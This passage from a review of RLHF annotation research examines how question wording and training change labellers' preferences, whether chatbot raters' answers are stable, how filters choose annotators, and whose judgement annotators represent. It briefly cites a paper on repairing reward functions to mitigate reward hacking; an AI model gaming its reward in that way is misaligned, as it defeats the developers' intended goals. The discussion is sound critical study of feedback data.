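Changing only the question takes much less effort than training labellers. Each group of nine people judged the van's paths by answering one of three questions. "Which path do you prefer?" was the control, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage regret. The wording about outcomes had a small effect in the intended direction (*p* < 0.05), while the wording about decisions had no significant effect (*p* = 0.69).

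In a version with tunnels, with ten people per group, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge paths by change in expected return. The wording didn't significantly move answers towards that model, but it did move them towards regret. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. As with moderation questions, a designer can't assume people will interpret a question as intended. The researchers had chosen the first two wordings by voting among themselves, so testing them on annotators first might have helped.

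The table shows the share of answers that matched the target model, and whether the algorithm learned better rewards from the influenced group than from the control group when it assumed that model.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Displayed statistic | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| Displayed statistic | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
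| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
| Training, new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
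| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

The smaller effects are less certain than their *p*-values suggest. The tests compared hundreds of individual answers, but these came from only nine or ten people per group. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, each person's 48 or so answers would count as about 14 independent ones. The 22-point effect of training people in partial return would still be significant, but the 10-point effect of the question about outcomes probably wouldn't be.

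The researchers also removed many people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, and recruited replacements. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but the people who remained may have differed between groups in ability or attention.

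### Answers that matched the model but taught it less

Partial return training raised the match between answers and model from 54% to 76%, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from the trained group than from the control group. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the choice of pairs. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had one path that ended early. To test this, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination and the other didn't, with answers generated from partial return. This improved the partial return algorithm's results for every group, so the lack of such pairs did matter. But the control group had judged the same 500 pairs, so that lack can't by itself explain why the trained group did worse.

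The content of the answers may explain the difference. The partial return algorithm learned good rewards from people trained in regret, even though it assumes that people answer by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mismatch, in which the algorithm can learn a move's optimal advantage instead of its true reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best move and negative for a worse one, so a van that follows these scores will still choose good moves. Untrained people's answers also leaned towards regret, so training them in partial return may have removed this accidental benefit.

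This explanation is untested. It also fits the experiment imperfectly, because the algorithm could adjust only a few general rewards, such as those for coins and brick. These can't fully express a move's optimal advantage, which depends on where the van is.

The learned rewards improved in the spaceship task too, even though regret training hadn't made people's answers match regret any better. The researchers judged all these improvements from graphs of how often the algorithm achieved near-optimal driving, without a statistical test. They split the same small set of answers into training sets in ten ways, which shows how much the result depends on the split but not how it would change with new people. The evidence that these interfaces change answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve what an algorithm learns.

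### Whether people's values stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that their interfaces change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In their view, someone trained in partial return still wants the van to reach its destination, but knows the question is only about the points on the path.

The claim can be checked because the researchers taught everyone the same rewards. Compared with the control group's answers, those of people trained in partial return fitted that model better and regret worse. If training had only helped people understand the rewards, their answers should have fitted both models better. The answers of people trained in regret did fit both models somewhat better, so they may also have come to understand the task better.

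In a survey, people rated their agreement with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Those trained in partial return apparently followed the rule without being fully persuaded by it. Their answers were therefore useful only to an algorithm that assumed they were following that rule, and would mislead anyone who read them as opinions about which path was better.

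This check is not possible when the values are personal. Suppose a taxi passenger prefers a fast, rough ride to a slow, smooth one, but chooses the smooth one after training that emphasises what happens during the ride. The training may have changed how the passenger interprets the question, or it may have made comfort seem more important. Both explanations predict the same answer, and there is no list of true rewards to test them against. The passenger may not have had a settled preference beforehand.

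Training people to add up points also requires a task with known point values. The spaceship task changed the rewards, but the researchers taught people the new ones before asking for their preferences. Someone comparing two taxi rides or two long conversations has no list of point values to learn, so that leaves general questions about outcomes or decisions, and these had the weakest effects.

### Changing the people or the algorithm

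For these short paths, the evidence favours changing the algorithm. People already lean towards regret, and their answers are more informative when the algorithm assumes it. Training people in partial return makes the computation easier, but it takes time, requires them to follow a rule they often disagree with and can remove information that the algorithm needs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that no model will match people's natural behaviour exactly, and that influencing people could narrow the gap whichever model a developer chooses. This argument applies best to regret training because people agreed with the rule, although the training had little effect beyond the task they trained on.

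A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between the models by selecting different pairs of paths. If two paths begin and end in the same places and the result of every move is certain, the terms for the van's prospects cancel and all three models favour the same path. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole journeys of this kind for its simulated preferences. But a preference between two long journeys gives little indication of which moves made one better.

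Another option is to change the question and have the algorithm take the change into account. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compare a robot's attempts on named qualities such as speed or safety, including ones they suggest themselves. The reward model receives the name of the quality along with the answer, so it doesn't have to treat a judgement about speed as a judgement about overall quality. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses pairs that differ mainly in the features it needs to learn about, and its preference model assumes that people attend to some features more than others. That assumption could still be wrong, but it can vary from one question to the next.

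Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these preference models largely disappear when a chatbot's whole answer is treated as a single step, as in most chatbot training. They expect the choice of preference model to matter more when language models carry out longer tasks. They also suggest collecting labellers' answers under several preference models and learning from all of them. For example, an algorithm could learn from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

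## Whether annotators' answers about chatbots are stable

People who judge chatbots may have no settled preference until somebody asks for one. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining many answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. They examine the first two assumptions using ratings from two public datasets.

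### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people often gave very different answers when asked the same political questions at different times. On some issues, many of them seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may pick a number for the same reasons.

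A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change with the context. In one experiment, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who gave two scores, 87 and 54, to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

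A measurement artefact arises when the task is faulty or the annotator doesn't do it properly, as when someone gives a high score to a chatbot that only repeated the user's question. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, so it should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and help predict what they choose elsewhere.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repair tasks that produce artefacts. They accept that an unstable answer can still be worth training on. If someone prefers response A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model converts this to a modest score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. That gap is reasonable if the person is weighing relevant considerations differently each time, but not if the choice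 depends on which response came first.

### Asking again

In most of the proposed tests, a developer asks a person the same thing twice and compares the answers. The developer can reword an item without changing its meaning, show two answers in the opposite order, or repeat the item later, as in the test of the nine experts who relabelled web pages. Another test uses different items about the same value to see whether the person takes a coherent position on it.

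Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If 10,000 ratings cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to make fine distinctions between annotators. For example, if a developer excluded anyone who gave the same yes-or-no answer on fewer than 15 of 20 repeats, about 20% of people whose true consistency is 80% would be excluded by chance.

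Asking annotators the same question again also can't reveal that they understand a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To find such differences, researchers can compare people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and look for items that one group scores differently. If one group marks down sympathetic answers that contain no advice, interviews can help establish whether its members dislike sympathy or just don't call it help. If they dislike sympathy, a developer might give the groups different chatbots, but if they only use the word differently, the developer should define "helpful" more clearly.

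### The same answer with two scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The first screen of a conversation showed answers from up to four models, and later screens showed two answers from the model whose answer the participant had rated highest.

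Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 contained identical answers, so the differences in the other 71 may have been justified. When the researchers also required both answers to come from the same model, 44 pairs remained. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

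These shares describe only the cases that the researchers selected for inconsistency, so they don't mean that 57% of RLHF answers are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, but the researchers defined a non-attitude largely by whether the content gave people any reason for a preference.

In some of the 44 cases, the annotator may have given both ratings on the same screen. PRISM's later screens showed two samples from one model, which could have been word for word the same, especially in reply to a thank-you, and the researchers' filters didn't exclude such pairs. An annotator who noticed the duplicate might have scored only one of the answers carefully. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation if the slider started in the middle.

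The paper also claims that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar answers. I suspect this figure includes different answers to the same prompt, which people were supposed to tell apart. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with 55% of them inconsistent. Repeated answers are unlikely to account for so many pairs, but different answers to a shared prompt could, since PRISM's screens contain up to about 67,000 such pairs.

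### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the two prompts to be equally harmful in three pairs and decided which was worse in the other four.

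For the three equivalent pairs, 71% of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a similar request in different technical language at 0.

These ratings are inconsistent only if the prompts were equivalent, and one researcher decided that they were. The first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second is about how to "maximize reactor power output", which could sound like an engineering problem to someone who knows little about reactors. On average, people rated the first prompt 15 points higher. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the same danger in both prompts, rather than lacking values.

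The headline rate for this dataset, 36% of 673 pairs, is also too high because it counts every difference of at least 15 points, even where one prompt was meant to be more harmful. According to the paper's appendix, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, as the researchers had expected. Without those cases, the rate falls to about 20%.

### How the filter chose annotators

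The paper's best-known results, that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points, use another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

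$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings in the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings}}$$

The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. They then split the annotators at the median.

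This doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer again. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and drew most of their final prompts from the middle of that range. A careful annotator could therefore give prompts on the same theme very different ratings.

Suppose two people each rate five prompts about self-harm and five about privacy. The first person judges how dangerous each request is and rates the five prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second goes mainly by theme, rating the self-harm prompts 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100 and the privacy prompts 10, 15, 20, 20 and 25. The ratio is about 1.1 for the first person and 0.02 for the second. Each might repeat all ten ratings a month later, but the filter would probably remove the first person and keep the second.

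Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points higher than annotators with ratios above it. Removing one of these equal halves moves the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points, but the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as a shift caused by filtering.

The 18.6% is harder to trace. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the threshold. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from people with low ratios, and on 11 when they drew only from people with high ratios. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters.

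A random filter would also change some verdicts, especially in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. If 52 of 100 people rate a prompt as harmful, a random half of the 100 will reverse the majority about 30% of the time. The researchers don't report a comparison with a random filter, so it's unclear how many of the 17 changes are due to the inconsistency ratio.

Filtering may also remove people with distinct views. An annotator's ratio and average rating correlated at −0.65, so the filter mostly removes people who consider the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unstable answers, but someone who rates nearly everything about child harm close to 100 will tend to have a low ratio and a high average without being more stable than someone who distinguishes between requests.

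Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group. It could still remove a shared opinion, because people who agree about harm may differ in education or politics. The researchers leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

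### From unstable ratings to comparisons

Even real instability in ratings may do less harm in RLHF, because RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and someone who is stricter one day than the next can still prefer the same answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is more demanding than ranking and adds noise to each person's scores.

The conflicting scores for the reply to "Hello" would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons between those identical replies, because the model gives the same text the same score whichever copy the annotator prefers. A model trained on the ratings would learn to predict their average, about 53.

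Comparisons between different answers can still be unstable when the answers are close in quality. If impressions of each answer vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, Thurstone's formula predicts that people will choose the better answer 92% of the time when the true gap is 30 points, but only 59% of the time when it is five. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more concerned about political neutrality, emotional support and other questions of value. Because ratings and comparisons often disagree, a developer who trains on comparisons should test stability by repeating comparisons.

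### Behaving differently to teach a machine

People's answers can also depend on how they expect those answers to be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

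According to WashU, its researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained it.

The reason is uncertain because the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If participants were deliberately teaching the AI to be fair, their choices show how they want it to behave, which may be what a developer wants to know. But those choices would be misleading data for a model meant to predict how people act when no AI is learning from them.

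Repeating the same offer with the same instructions wouldn't reveal this effect, because a person could reject it every time. A developer would have to vary what annotators believe their answers will be used for. The effect may also differ in size when people judge chatbots, because, unlike in the game, they don't usually give up money by choosing one answer over another.

### Room for judgement

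Annotators may also choose consistently between answers for reasons the developer never learns. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". They compare it to the discretion of judges, who must decide cases where legal principles conflict or give no clear answer.

For example, a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating might ask a chatbot why. One answer lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third recommends rest and sleep. An annotator might want the chatbot to be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but their choice depends on which of these principles they put first. A recorded preference for the second answer doesn't show how they ranked the principles, or what they would choose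 if the referral were more alarming.

Buyl and colleagues analysed two datasets of human preferences about safety, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. They conclude that annotators have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily, including by choosing against a list of principles. Such a choice isn't always arbitrary, though, because the annotator may have noticed something the list leaves out. Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but that RLHF didn't necessarily pass them on to the chatbot.

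An interface could make this discretion easier to examine by asking which answer better follows each principle before asking for an overall choice. If an annotator prefers the first answer for accuracy and the second for reassurance, the overall choice shows how they resolved the conflict. This would take longer, and answering the separate questions might change the overall choice.

### Whose judgement the developer wants

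How much discretion annotators should have depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide, even if the designers disagree. Coyne argues that this authority requires a random or representative group of annotators and a developer who agrees to accept their decisions.

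OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mainly fits the "extension" category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In Coyne's view, Anthropic's early work on RLHF fits the "evidence" category better, because the company mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

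Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains an offensive word. Answer A prints the word and answer B masks it. Of 100 annotators, 40 prefer A and 60 prefer B.

| Annotators' role | A suitable question | What the developer does with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Which answer best fits company policy? | Asks the designers. If they choose A, A becomes the label and the 60 get clearer instructions. |
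| Give evidence about a fact | Which answer reproduces the lyrics accurately? | Checks the published lyrics or relies on people who know the song. |
| Give evidence about a community | Which answer would most people find acceptable? | Keeps the 60% as an estimate of opinion and checks whether the sample is representative. |
| Decide with authority | Which answer should the chatbot give? | Applies the agreed voting rule. Under majority rule, B wins even if the designers prefer A. |

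A developer who wants to know what the community thinks may need to correct for differences between the annotators and the community. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are under 35, and 55% of them prefer B, compared with 80% of the 20 older annotators. If only 40% of the community is under 35, weighting the answers by age raises the estimated share who prefer B from 60% to 70%. Designers who want annotators to apply company policy don't need this correction, because the community's opinion doesn't determine the right label.

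An annotator's role also affects how a developer should treat them if they change their answer. If the annotator is applying company policy, the designers can say which answer was right. If the annotator is giving evidence, the developer can average the two answers or give that person less weight. But if the annotator has authority to decide, excluding them takes away their vote. It would be fairer to let them think again and count their final answer. The PluriHarms filter would be especially hard to defend on such a panel, because it would exclude half the members and leave a group that takes a stricter view of harm.

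Coyne recommends collecting judgements separately for different qualities. Designers could set the chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge could check a drug dose, and a representative panel could decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict.

Each role also needs its own question. In its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether they should apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions affect the way annotators approach the task. Rewording alone may not be enough, since asking people which of the delivery van's paths showed better decision-making had no significant effect on their answers.
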